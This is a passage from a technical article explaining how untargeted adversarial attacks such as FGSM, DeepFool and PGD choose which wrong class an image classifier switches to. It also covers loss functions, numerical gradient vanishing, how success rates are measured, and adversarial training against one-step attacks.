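The runner-up has the highest score of the wrong classes, so it has both the smallest margin and the largest share of the weight. A one-point lead over another wrong class gives it 2.7 times that class's weight, and a five-point lead gives it 148 times.

If q₂, the runner-up's share, is close to 1, the weighted average is almost the same as d₂, and the step is close to sign(d₂). To first order, sign(d₂) is the step that most reduces the margin to the runner-up under a max-norm limit. The untargeted attack then acts like a targeted attack toward the runner-up.

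With two classes, q₂ is always 1 because there is only one wrong class, which is why FGSM is exact for logistic regression. With more classes, the step is usually a compromise. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes at once.

The compromise often still favours the runner-up when q₂ is well below 1, because the step depends only on signs. For the husky photograph, the Eskimo dog has 7.4 times the ship's share, so the ship can reverse the sign only at pixels where its derivative has the opposite sign to the Eskimo dog's and more than 7.4 times the magnitude.

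Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, group the terms by rank instead. With subscripts that give each class's rank on the clean image, the gradient is:

∇J = (1 − p₁)∇(z₂ − z₁) + (1 − p₁ − p₂)∇(z₃ − z₂) + …

For the husky photograph, the weights are 0.133 for raising the Eskimo dog's score relative to the husky's and 0.016 for raising the ship's score relative to the Eskimo dog's. The second term subtracts 0.016 from the Eskimo dog's 0.133, leaving the 0.117 in the table. Yu and colleagues consider the first term critical because an untargeted attack succeeds when the highest wrong score passes the original class's score.

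This assumes the clean prediction is correct. If it is wrong and the attacker uses the true label, the step tends to strengthen the existing mistake, because the top-ranked class already has the largest share of the probability.

### The crossing rule

Let m_j be the original class's margin over class j on the clean image. To first order, and ignoring clipping, a step of size ε changes the difference between the two scores to:

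z_j − z_y = −m_j + ε (s · d_j)

The quantity s · d_j is class j's slope, or the number of points it gains on the original class for each grey level of step size. Class j overtakes the original class when:

ε > m_j / (s · d_j)

This requires a positive slope. A class with a slope of zero or less never overtakes the original class, however large the step.

To become the new prediction, a class must also be ahead of all the other wrong classes. If class k has a steeper slope than the runner-up, it passes the runner-up at:

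ε = (m_k − m₂) / (s · d_k − s · d₂)

The average of the slopes, weighted by the shares q_j, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Σ q_j d_j. This average is positive unless the gradient is zero, so at least one wrong class, though not necessarily the runner-up, always gains on the original class.

### An example with three classes

Suppose the husky photograph had only four pixel values, and the directions were d₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) for the Eskimo dog and d₃ = (3, −3, 3, 3) for the ship.

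| Pixel value | Eskimo dog (d₂) | Ship (d₃) | Weighted average | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 1.24 | + |
| Second | −1 | −3 | −1.24 | − |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 1.24 | + |
| Fourth | −1 | 3 | −0.52 | − |

The two classes require opposite changes only at the fourth pixel value. The ship's derivative there is three times as large, but the Eskimo dog's share is 7.4 times as large, so the step changes that value in the direction that favors the Eskimo dog.

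The Eskimo dog's slope is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the ship's is 3 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 6. The Eskimo dog has a margin of 2 to close, so it overtakes the husky at ε = 0.5. The ship has a margin of 4 and overtakes the husky at ε = 0.67, but it stays behind the Eskimo dog until ε = (4 − 2) / (6 − 4) = 1.

| Step size (ε) | Eskimo dog minus husky | Ship minus husky | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.0 | −2.5 | Siberian husky |
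| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Eskimo dog |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Container ship |

The runner-up, Eskimo dog, has the highest score for step sizes between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, the ship has the highest score because its steeper slope makes up for its lower starting score, even though the step was the best possible one for the Eskimo dog.

### When another class wins

As ε grows, the predicted class depends less on the starting scores and more on how fast each score rises with ε. In a linear model, the class whose score rises fastest always becomes the prediction once the step is large enough.

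A runner-up that closely resembles the original class may have a shallow slope. If a network recognises huskies and Eskimo dogs by the same ears and fur, the gradients of their scores will be similar, and d₂, the difference between those gradients, will be small. A change that lowers one score then lowers the other too. The shallow slope therefore reduces the advantage that a similar breed gets from its small margin.

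A class with large derivatives can also change the step itself. If the ship's score were 2 instead of 1, its share would rise from 0.119 to 0.269. The weighted average at the fourth pixel value would become slightly positive, making the step (+, −, +, +). The Eskimo dog's slope would fall to 2 and the ship's would rise to 12. The ship would overtake the husky at ε = 0.25, whereas the Eskimo dog would need ε = 1. The Eskimo dog would still be the runner-up on the clean image, but it would not have the highest score at any step size.

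The runner-up can fall further behind the original class. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the runner-up has 60% of the remainder and a third class has 40%, with d₂ = (1, 1) and d₃ = (−3, −3). The weighted average is −0.6 for both values, so FGSM lowers both. For each grey level of change, the third class gains 6 points on the original class and the runner-up loses 2.

With 1,000 classes, many small probabilities can add up to more than the runner-up's. If the runner-up scores 7 points higher than each of the other 998 wrong classes, it is about 1,100 times as probable as any one of them, but it has only 52% of the wrong classes' total probability. With a lead of 3 points, it would have 2%.

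The step's direction depends on how the other classes' gradients are related. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average, leaving −∇z_y as the main term. The step then mainly lowers the original class's score, which brings all the wrong classes closer at similar rates. The runner-up loses most of its influence on the direction but still has the smallest margin. If many of the other classes are similar, such as the 120 dog breeds, their gradients may reinforce each other. If the runner-up is a ship class, it could then affect the step less than the lower-ranked dog classes do together.

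The crossing rule also uses slopes from the clean image, which become less accurate as the perturbation grows. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, measured this on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 by comparing the activations just before the last layer with a linear prediction. An ordinary network departed from the prediction much more than an adversarially trained one, for which the prediction stayed accurate up to about the perturbation size used in training. The crossing rule should therefore be more reliable for adversarially trained networks and for small steps.

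Iterative attacks can end at a different class from FGSM even if the scores are exactly linear, because the shares change between steps. Suppose an attacker takes many tiny steps in the three-class example. The ship gains on the Eskimo dog from the start. After about 0.45 grey levels, the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.1, and the ship's share has reached a quarter. The step then changes direction at the fourth pixel value, which raises the ship's slope from 6 to 12. The ship's score passes the Eskimo dog's after about 0.56 grey levels. With a limit of 0.75, FGSM ends at the Eskimo dog and the iterative attack ends at the ship.

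### How DeepFool chooses a class

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an untargeted attack that chooses its class explicitly. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Under a max-norm limit, it picks the class with the lowest value of:

m_j / ‖d_j‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute derivatives in d_j, which is the steepest slope that class j could have. Class j reaches this slope only if the step is sign(d_j). The FGSM crossing rule has the same numerator, but it divides by the slope along the single step that FGSM uses for all classes.

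| | Eskimo dog | Container ship |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 4 |
| Slope along the FGSM step | 4 | 6 |
| ε needed with FGSM | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Steepest possible slope | 4 | 12 |
| ε needed with the class's own best step | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The runner-up has the second-highest score, but another class can require smaller pixel changes to reach. Here, DeepFool would choose the ship, although its score is the lowest of the three. At ε = 0.4, FGSM leaves the photograph classified as a husky, but the step (+, −, +, +) would change the classification to ship. DeepFool is certain to choose the runner-up only when no other class has a ‖d_j‖₁ large enough to offset its larger margin.

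For a deep network, the formula is only a local approximation. DeepFool therefore moves the image to the estimated boundary, recomputes all the margins and gradients, and chooses a class again, possibly a different one, until the prediction changes. In the experiments, the researchers enlarged the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. The procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

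Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the Euclidean lengths of FGSM and DeepFool perturbations on ImageNet. For FGSM, they used the smallest step size that made a network misclassify 90% of the images. Relative to the length of the image, the average FGSM perturbation was 13 times as long as DeepFool's on CaffeNet and about 25 times as long on GoogLeNet. The choice of class explains at most part of this gap. DeepFool also adapts the size of the change to each image and recomputes its gradients, and the Euclidean measure puts a max-norm attack such as FGSM at a disadvantage. DeepFool took about ten times as much time per image.

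FGSM and DeepFool sometimes lead to the same wrong class. In the example that opens the DeepFool paper, both changed the label of a photograph from "whale" to "turtle". The paper also reports that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool a network on some images, even with a very large ε. In terms of the crossing rule, this could happen if no wrong class overtakes the original one along the chosen direction, or if the slopes change before one does.

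### Losses that push towards one rival

An attacker can make the runner-up the explicit goal by replacing the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss:

max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y

It is often called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who wrote *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its gradient on a correctly classified image is d₂, with no contribution from lower-ranked classes. The loss becomes positive exactly when the prediction becomes wrong, whereas cross-entropy has no fixed threshold that marks this change.

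Xie and colleagues point out that the margin loss is the sum of an untargeted and a targeted loss, −log p_y + log p₂. For the husky photograph, this is 0.143 − 2.143 = −2, which is the Eskimo dog's score minus the husky's. The first term pushes the original class down, and the second pushes the strongest rival up and all the other classes down.

In the three-class example, one sign step on the margin loss is (+, −, +, −), the same as the FGSM step, so the ship still has the highest score above ε = 1. If the ship's score is 2, the steps differ. The margin loss doesn't include the ship's score, and its step needs ε = 0.5 to change the prediction, whereas FGSM needs only 0.25. Targeting only the runner-up is therefore a disadvantage when another class is easier to reach.

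In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) give an example with a single input value and three classes. One rival class outscores the other on part of the permitted range but can never pass the original class there or elsewhere in the range. The other rival can pass the original class if the input moves the opposite way. An iterative attack on the margin loss that starts where the first rival scores higher follows that rival to the edge of the range and fails.

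Gowal and colleagues tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes, attacking each from two random starting points. When a permitted change could cause a misclassification, the margin-loss attack succeeded 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. They also proved that attacking each wrong class separately always finds the best perturbation in a linear model if the set of permitted changes is convex.

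They also tried this approach on three robustly trained ImageNet networks, with a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels. Targeting just the two highest-ranked wrong classes separately lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. This suggests that for some images, an attack can reach the third-ranked class when attacks aimed at the runner-up or at all classes together fail.

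Comparisons of the margin loss with cross-entropy give mixed results. Croce and Hein ran an iterative attack on 43 models from papers on robust training and other defences. The models' average accuracy was 54.00% when the attack used cross-entropy and 49.46% when it used the margin loss. Yu and colleagues found a smaller difference on two robustly trained ImageNet networks. The margin loss lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 27.14%, compared with 29.30% for cross-entropy, but it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy to 32.24%, compared with 32.16% for cross-entropy.

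*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that the margin loss is the most reliable single loss on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. Switching from one loss to the other during an attack worked better than using either alone. Ding and colleagues found the gradient of the margin loss unstable because it jumps whenever a different class becomes the strongest rival, so they used the soft version in training. All of these experiments used attacks with many steps, which can switch rivals along the way if a different one becomes strongest, whereas a single-step attack cannot.

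### When a near-certain prediction stops the attack

In exact arithmetic, the factor 1 − p_y never affects the FGSM step, however small it is, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Croce and Hein explain that when p_y is very close to 1, the probabilities of all the wrong classes are close to 0, and the computed gradient can become exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the clean image unchanged.

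Their explanation is that standard single-precision numbers cannot represent values much below 2⁻¹²⁷ (about 6 × 10⁻³⁹). A wrong class's probability falls below this when its logit is more than about 88 below the top class's. Individual derivatives can round to zero at smaller gaps, because backpropagation multiplies these tiny probabilities by other numbers on the way back to the pixels.

The direction of the step can change well before that. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin is more than about 17 points. If the software computes p_y − 1 directly, the term that pushes the original class down becomes zero, while the very small terms that push the wrong classes up remain. The step is then roughly sign(∇z₂) instead of sign(d₂), so it is chosen only to raise the runner-up's score and not to lower the original class's score.

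Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 paper on a defence against attacks. After 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, the network's accuracy fell only from 81.30% to 78.94%, and almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They then divided all the scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss, which made the attack much more effective. The division keeps the ranking of the classes, and so the predictions, the same, but it brings the probabilities back into a range the computer can represent. AutoAttack, which does not rely on cross-entropy alone, lowered the accuracy to 40.22%.

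Yu and colleagues report similar results for what appears to be the same network. Its accuracy was 79.12% under an attack using cross-entropy loss but 40.07% under one using margin loss, whose gradient does not contain the factor 1 − p_y. High accuracy under FGSM can therefore result from a vanishing gradient rather than from resistance to small changes.

The problem had already misled researchers about defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that the method had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation caused an unmodified attack to fail by making the inputs to softmax larger. When they artificially reduced those inputs and made two other minor changes to the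 attack, it produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of the MNIST digits.

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a targeted attack on a network that is confident in some class r, the gradient of the loss for target c is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_c. This gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more certain of r. It approaches zero only when the network is nearly certain of the target, and by then the attack has succeeded. An attacker who faces a near-certain prediction can therefore target the runner-up and subtract the sign of that gradient. The result is approximately sign(d₂), the step that untargeted FGSM would take if q₂ were close to 1.

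Another solution is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein divide the margin loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio. For the husky photograph, this ratio is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all the scores are multiplied by 10. On the same 43 models, attacks using it lowered average accuracy to 48.53%, slightly lower than with the margin loss.

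Yu and colleagues instead keep cross-entropy and rescale each image's scores. An earlier version of their method divides all the scores by the margin between the top two classes, so that the margin is always 1. The newer version calculates the scale that makes the runner-up's term in the gradient as large as possible, which reduces the relative effect of rounding.

Rescaling the scores leaves the classifier's ranking of the classes unchanged for every image, but it changes the shares, so it can also change which wrong class the one-step attack produces. Dividing the husky photograph's scores by their margin of 2 gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The ship's share rises from 0.119 to 0.269, which is enough to reverse the fourth sign in the three-class example. The step becomes (+, −, +, +), and the prediction changes to "container ship" at ε = 0.33 instead of to "Eskimo dog" at ε = 0.5.

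## Which classes images are moved to in experiments

The crossing rule implies that the runner-up class should often, but not always, become the new label. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) named two ranks that describe what an attack does in practice. The new label's old rank is the rank of the newly predicted class on the clean image, and the old label's new rank is the rank of the original class after the attack.

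Suppose a classifier ranks "Siberian husky" first and "container ship" third on the clean image, but ranks "container ship" first and "Siberian husky" fifth after the attack. The new label's old rank is 3 and the old label's new rank is 5. If the attack only swaps the top two classes, both ranks are 2.

### How often the runner-up wins

The most direct count of which classes images are moved to uses photographs of scenes, not ImageNet images. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) attacked three classifiers for Places365, a dataset with 365 classes such as churches and bus interiors. They recorded where each new class had ranked in the classifier's predictions for the clean image.

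| Attack | Network | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Second to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | AlexNet | 29.9% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 58.2% |
| Untargeted FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 16.7% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 70.4% |
| Untargeted FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.1% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.4% | 13.8% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 97.1% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 17.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
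| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 18.4% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 92.1% |

If the new class were random, it would be the class originally ranked second about 0.3% of the time. FGSM moved images to that class more than a hundred times as often, and more than twice as often as to the class ranked third. But on every network, images moved to the second-ranked class less than half of the time. On AlexNet, 42% of the new classes had originally ranked sixth or lower.

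DeepFool moved images to the runner-up class in 66–73% of cases. It stops just past the nearest boundary, so it should move images to classes with small margins more often than FGSM does. Its figures are less certain. The ResNet-50 figures are all multiples of 1/38 and the ResNet-18 figures are multiples of 1/76, so they may come from a few dozen images, although the validation set has 36,500. For AlexNet, the figures for the four separate ranks add up to 94.7%, not 97.1%.

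### One step or several

The FGSM in this experiment probably took several steps. Li and colleagues do not give the number, but they call the attack N-FGSM and cite Kurakin and colleagues' paper introducing the basic iterative method. An earlier paper by the same group, *Scene Privacy Protection* (Li, Shamsabadi and colleagues), lists one-step FGSM and N-FGSM separately and defines N-FGSM as the iterative version. Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues (2020) say in a footnote to *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* that by "FGSM" they mean the iterative attack.

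The attack also seems to have stopped as soon as the prediction changed, since the standard version in the 2022 experiment only has to mislead the classifier, whereas a variant continues until the new class reaches a chosen probability. An attack that stops at the first change ends at whichever class overtakes the original one first. A single step of fixed size can carry the image further, to a point where a class whose score rises faster has passed the runner-up. The 30–41% is therefore evidence about which class an untargeted attack reaches first, and one-step FGSM on ImageNet could give a higher or lower figure.

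Li and colleagues tried to guess an image's original class from the class the attack moved it to. They used half of the validation set to record which original classes tended to lead to each new class, then guessed the original classes for the other half. For AlexNet, the first guess was right 15.8% of the time, and one of the first five was right 37.3% of the time. When the attack continued until the new class had a probability of at least 0.9, these figures fell to 8.3% and 21.6%.

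Li and colleagues believe that the attack often cannot reach such a high probability with the class it would normally move the image to, so it moves the image to another. This fits the crossing rule, under which the starting scores matter less as the image moves further. However, they did not report the original ranks for these more confident errors, so the change of class is an inference from the lower success at guessing.

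Some of the moves are very regular. In *Scene Privacy Protection*, the iterative attack turned "bus interior" into "train interior" 38% of the time.

### How far the original class falls on ImageNet

For ImageNet, there is better evidence about how far the original class falls in the ranking than about which class replaces it at the top. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) attacked four networks on 10,000 validation images that were correctly classified before the attack. They measured the fooling rate at rank K (FR@K), the share of images whose original class ends up below rank K.

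Suppose an attack leaves the original classes of five photographs at ranks 1, 2, 2, 8 and 60. FR@1, the ordinary success rate, is 80% because four of the five predictions changed. FR@2 is 40% because the original class is still in second place for two of those four photographs. FR@10 is 20%, and FR@100 is zero.

Mopuri and colleagues calculated the rate for values of K from 1 to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. A larger area means the attack pushes the original class further down the ranking on more images. The scale appears to run from 0, if no prediction changes, to 1, if every original class leaves the top 100.

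| Network | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

FGSM and PGD could change each pixel value by up to 10 grey levels, while DeepFool has no such limit. Across 10,000 images, DeepFool never pushed the original class below third place, and Mopuri and colleagues report that it almost always just swapped the top two classes.

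This may be compatible with the Places365 result, where DeepFool moved images to a class other than the runner-up about a third of the time, because FR@K only records where the original class ends up. If DeepFool moves an image just far enough for the third-ranked class to win, the original class can still finish second, which gives the same FR@K as a swap with the runner-up. The two results also come from different datasets.

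FGSM's scores are 10 to 35 times as high as DeepFool's, even though FGSM fails on more images. FGSM's low score of 0.19 on ResNet-152 could mean either that the attack left many predictions unchanged or that it changed them without pushing the original class far down.

A single FGSM step of 16 grey levels usually does much more than swap a network's top two classes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report error rates for the four Inception networks after such a step. Dividing each network's top-5 error by its top-1 error shows that the true class was outside the top five in 65–79% of the misclassified images. For Inception v3 on clean images, the share is about 28%.

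The large step size does not explain this. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* also reports results for 102 random images at each of several step sizes. At a step size of 2 grey levels, top-1 accuracy was 35.3% and top-5 accuracy was 53.9%, so the true class was outside the top five in about 71% of the top-1 errors.

In the same experiment, the true class sometimes moved back up the ranking when the researchers printed the adversarial images and photographed the prints. Printing and photographing an image blurs fine detail, which weakens the perturbation. The researchers selected FGSM images that the classifier had confidently misclassified, with the true class outside the top five. With a step of 8 grey levels, the true class returned to the top five for 70.8% of the photographs, but to first place for only 14.6%. With a step of 16 grey levels, the figures were 39.4% and 5.1%.

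One step had a similar effect on Places365. *Scene Privacy Protection* gives results for ResNet-50 on 3,000 photographs of places that people might want to keep private. A step of 0.007, or about 2 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, lowered top-1 accuracy from 56.4% to 10.6% and top-5 accuracy from 86.5% to 46.1%. The true class was outside the top five in 60% of the errors after the step, compared with 31% of the errors on clean photographs.

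### Average ranks under multi-step attacks

Even when an attack pushes the original class out of the top five, the new top class may be the one that ranked second before the attack. Neither Mopuri and colleagues nor Kurakin and colleagues report how often this happened. Ganeshan and colleagues measured the new top class's earlier rank on ImageNet networks, but for attacks that take several steps.

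The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition. Each attack took five steps of 1 grey level, with a total limit of 4. The table compares PGD using cross-entropy, the loss that FGSM uses, with PGD using the margin loss. Both attacks start from the predicted class, and each figure is an average over the images that the attack made the network misclassify.

| Network | Cross-entropy: winner's old rank | Cross-entropy: original's new rank | Margin loss: winner's old rank | Margin loss: original's new rank |
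|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57 | 308 | 6 | 29 |
| ResNet-152 | 21 | 247 | 5 | 22 |
| Inception v3 | 62 | 525 | 22 | 64 |
| PNASNet-Large | 124 | 336 | 59 | 71 |

A random wrong class would have an average old rank of about 500, so both attacks tend to move images to classes that already ranked fairly high. The averages do not show how often images moved to the runner-up, because a few moves to very low-ranked classes can raise an average a lot. If 90% of images moved to the runner-up and the rest moved to the class in 500th place, the average would be about 52, close to the figure for VGG-16.

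The margin loss led to higher-ranked winners on all four networks. This is what the gradients of the two losses predict.

Under cross-entropy, the original class fell many more places in the ranking than the newly predicted class rose. On ResNet-152, the newly predicted class had ranked 21st on average before the attack, while the original class dropped to 247th. The attack keeps lowering the original class's score after the prediction has changed, so hundreds of other classes overtake it.

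Targeting the least likely class had the opposite effect. On ResNet-152, the class predicted after the attack had ranked 594th on average before it, while the original class fell only to 90th. An attack can therefore produce a very unlikely label without removing as much of the evidence for the original one.

### Images that fool a second network

Errors tend to be milder when the altered image is given to a different network. Kurakin and colleagues found that the true class was outside the top five predictions in 43–56% of the errors that FGSM images caused on a second network, compared with 65–79% on the network that supplied the gradient. For the basic iterative method, the share on the second network was 31–41%, not far above the 28% for errors on clean images.

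Ozbulak and colleagues examined which classes networks predict for altered images. They altered 19,025 ImageNet images with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, both of which take many steps. Each attack aimed to make one network predict a chosen class. The researchers then collected 289,244 examples that transferred to another of their seven networks.

On the clean images, the second network ranked the original class first. It ranked the new class second or third in 59.6% of the examples, and second to fifth in 71.1%. The top-five figure was almost the same for the two attacks, at 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for the other attack.

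These percentages are similar to the 58–74% for Places365, but the experiments were different. The attacker never used the second network's gradients, so the perturbation was not designed to raise any particular score on that network. The second network's small margins may therefore matter more than its slopes. The PGD perturbations could also reach 38 grey levels, which is large enough to see. The researchers tested the image after every step and stopped once it fooled a network, which favours nearby classes.

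Ozbulak and colleagues also used the WordNet hierarchy to test whether the new class belonged to the same group as the true one. The last column shows how often this would happen if the new class were chosen at random from the other 999.

| Group | Classes in the group | New class in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
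| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Fungi | 7 | 23.6% | 0.6% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Group size does not explain how often images stay in their group, although a larger group has more classes an image can move to without leaving it. Clothing has nearly four times as many classes as the felines, but a lower percentage of its images stay in the group. Felines look alike, while clothing includes items as different as shoes and hats. The "mechanism" group brings together devices by function, and its images stay in the group hardly more often than chance.

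Canine photographs were also easier to turn into transferable examples. They made up 13% of the original images but 18% of the successful ones.

### Similar meaning and similar appearance

Mopuri and colleagues tested the similarity between original and new labels on the attacked networks themselves, using two measures. The first is Wu–Palmer similarity, which compares the depth of two words' closest shared ancestor in WordNet with the depth of the words. Two breeds of dog share an ancestor far down the hierarchy, so they score close to 1. The researchers counted a new label as a serious semantic error if its similarity to the original was below 0.7, a threshold that 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes fall below.

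The other measure concerns appearance, as the network represents it. Each class has its own set of weights in the last layer, and the researchers calculated the cosine of the angle between two classes' weights:

similarity(i, j) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Classes that respond to the same features have similar weights. About 95% of class pairs score below 0.1, the researchers' threshold for a serious visual error.

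By both measures, FGSM and PGD caused more serious confusion than DeepFool, and universal perturbations caused the most serious. Universal perturbations apply one fixed pattern to every image and tend to move many different images into the same few classes. Even so, when the researchers attacked GoogLeNet on 800 photographs of dogs, all the attacks designed for individual images often changed the prediction from one breed to another.

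The runner-up class can differ in meaning from the top class. In one DeepFool example, GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit. Their Wu–Palmer similarity is only 0.46, but both have a bumpy, rounded surface, and the new label had ranked second on the clean image. Context can also make a class with a different meaning the runner-up. Photographs labelled "eggnog" usually show a bowl of it, and the network's weights for "eggnog" and "mixing bowl" have a similarity of 0.25, far above the threshold.

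The crossing rule uses scores, which depend on what the network has learned to detect, so visual similarity should affect which class an image is moved to more than position in WordNet does. ImageNet's animal classes that are close in WordNet usually also look alike.

### A golden retriever becomes a Saluki

MathWorks' *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification*, a MATLAB tutorial, gives a typical example. An ImageNet network correctly classifies a photograph of a golden retriever. Untargeted FGSM then changes each pixel value by at most 1 grey level, and the prediction becomes "Saluki", a slender breed of hound. The altered photograph looks the same as the original.

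MathWorks then notes that untargeted FGSM may only change the prediction from one kind of dog to another, and introduces a second attack that targets "great white shark". The attack uses 30 small steps and limits the change to 5 grey levels, and the network predicts a shark.

The tutorial prints only the top class, so it is unclear whether the Saluki was the runner-up. The software also includes some randomness, so another run could produce a different breed. How much harder the shark was to reach can't be measured by comparing the two attacks, because the second had both more steps and a higher limit.

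### Whether a change of breed counts as success

By the usual definition, the Saluki and the shark are equally successful. Researchers disagree about whether they should be.

Kurakin and colleagues called confusions between sled dogs uninteresting, and Ganeshan and colleagues report that later researchers also regarded an attack as weak if it made a classifier label a hound as a terrier. One reason is that such mistakes are less harmful than others. Mopuri and colleagues contrast confusing two dog breeds with mislabeling a stop sign on a highway, which could cause an accident. They add that dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet's classes, so an attack can achieve a high success rate partly by confusing breeds, and people who see only that rate may think the classifier is worse than it is.

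Ozbulak and colleagues argue that a classifier unsure between two terrier breeds could confuse them after almost any change to the image. They therefore call many of these errors plausible misclassifications and question whether they are adversarial successes.

There is also evidence that a network can keep much of its information about an image after the predicted label changes. Ganeshan and colleagues took images that PGD had altered to fool Inception v3 and gave them to a captioning system built on the same network. The captions' score, based on agreement with captions written by people, fell from 103 to 48, so the damage went beyond the label. But pure noise scored about 3, so the network's internal features still described much of the picture.

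The argument for counting every label change is that the attack is meant to test whether a network is sensitive to things that should not matter. A person sees the same dog in both pictures, so an invisible change should not make a network that had recognised the dog correctly name another breed. Mopuri and colleagues accept this point, writing that from the perspective of robustness, all label changes should count equally and a robust system should avoid any of them.

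Closeness in a hierarchy also doesn't reliably show how harmful a mistake would be. Of the transferred snake images, 53.1% stayed among the snake classes, but mistaking an Indian cobra for a garter snake could be more dangerous than mistaking it for a rope. Confusing two breeds would also matter in a system that identifies breeds. Setting any similarity threshold, such as 0.7 on the Wu–Palmer scale, means judging which mistakes are acceptable.

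The attacker's purpose can determine which class an image should be moved to. *Scene Privacy Protection* is about people who want to stop websites from automatically working out where their photographs were taken. Changing "bus interior" to "train interior" does little to protect them, because the new label still reveals that the person was on public transport. The researchers therefore designed a targeted attack that picks a random class from those to which the network assigns a low probability. It removed the true class from ResNet-50's top five for 94.4% of the photographs, compared with 53.9% for one FGSM step.

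The number of successes depends heavily on how success is defined. Of the 289,244 transferred examples, 45,089 moved from one canine class to another, so excluding these would remove 15.6% of the successes. Excluding every example whose new class was already among the top five predictions for the clean image would remove 71.1%.

The choice of success measure can reverse the ranking of attacks. DeepFool changes nearly every prediction, so it beats FGSM on the ordinary success rate. But FGSM pushes the original class further down the classifier's ranking and more often produces a label with a different meaning. The ordinary rate is the right measure of a classifier's sensitivity, and it should include changes from one breed to another. Estimating harm also requires knowing the new labels and how serious each mistake would be in the application.

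## What happens when a classifier is trained against the one-step attack

Adversarial training is a defence against FGSM in which the network is trained on attacked images with their correct labels. It can make a network almost immune to a single-step attack, but this immunity is often misleading because an attack with several steps may still fool the network on nearly every image.

### Learning from altered images

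Ideally, training would lower the loss for the worst permitted change to each image:

min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the change to the image, and the sum runs over the training images. For a deep network, the inner maximum is too hard to find exactly, so adversarial training uses the result of a practical attack instead. Each training step attacks a small batch of images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the gradients change whenever the weights do.

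Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack and gave clean and altered images equal weight:

0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), y)

On MNIST, training against FGSM lowered a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean images also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But when the trained network misclassified an FGSM image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. FGSM images made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the new one, slightly more than images made with the new network's own gradient. This was an early hint of a problem, because attacks that use a network's own gradient normally cause more errors than transferred ones.

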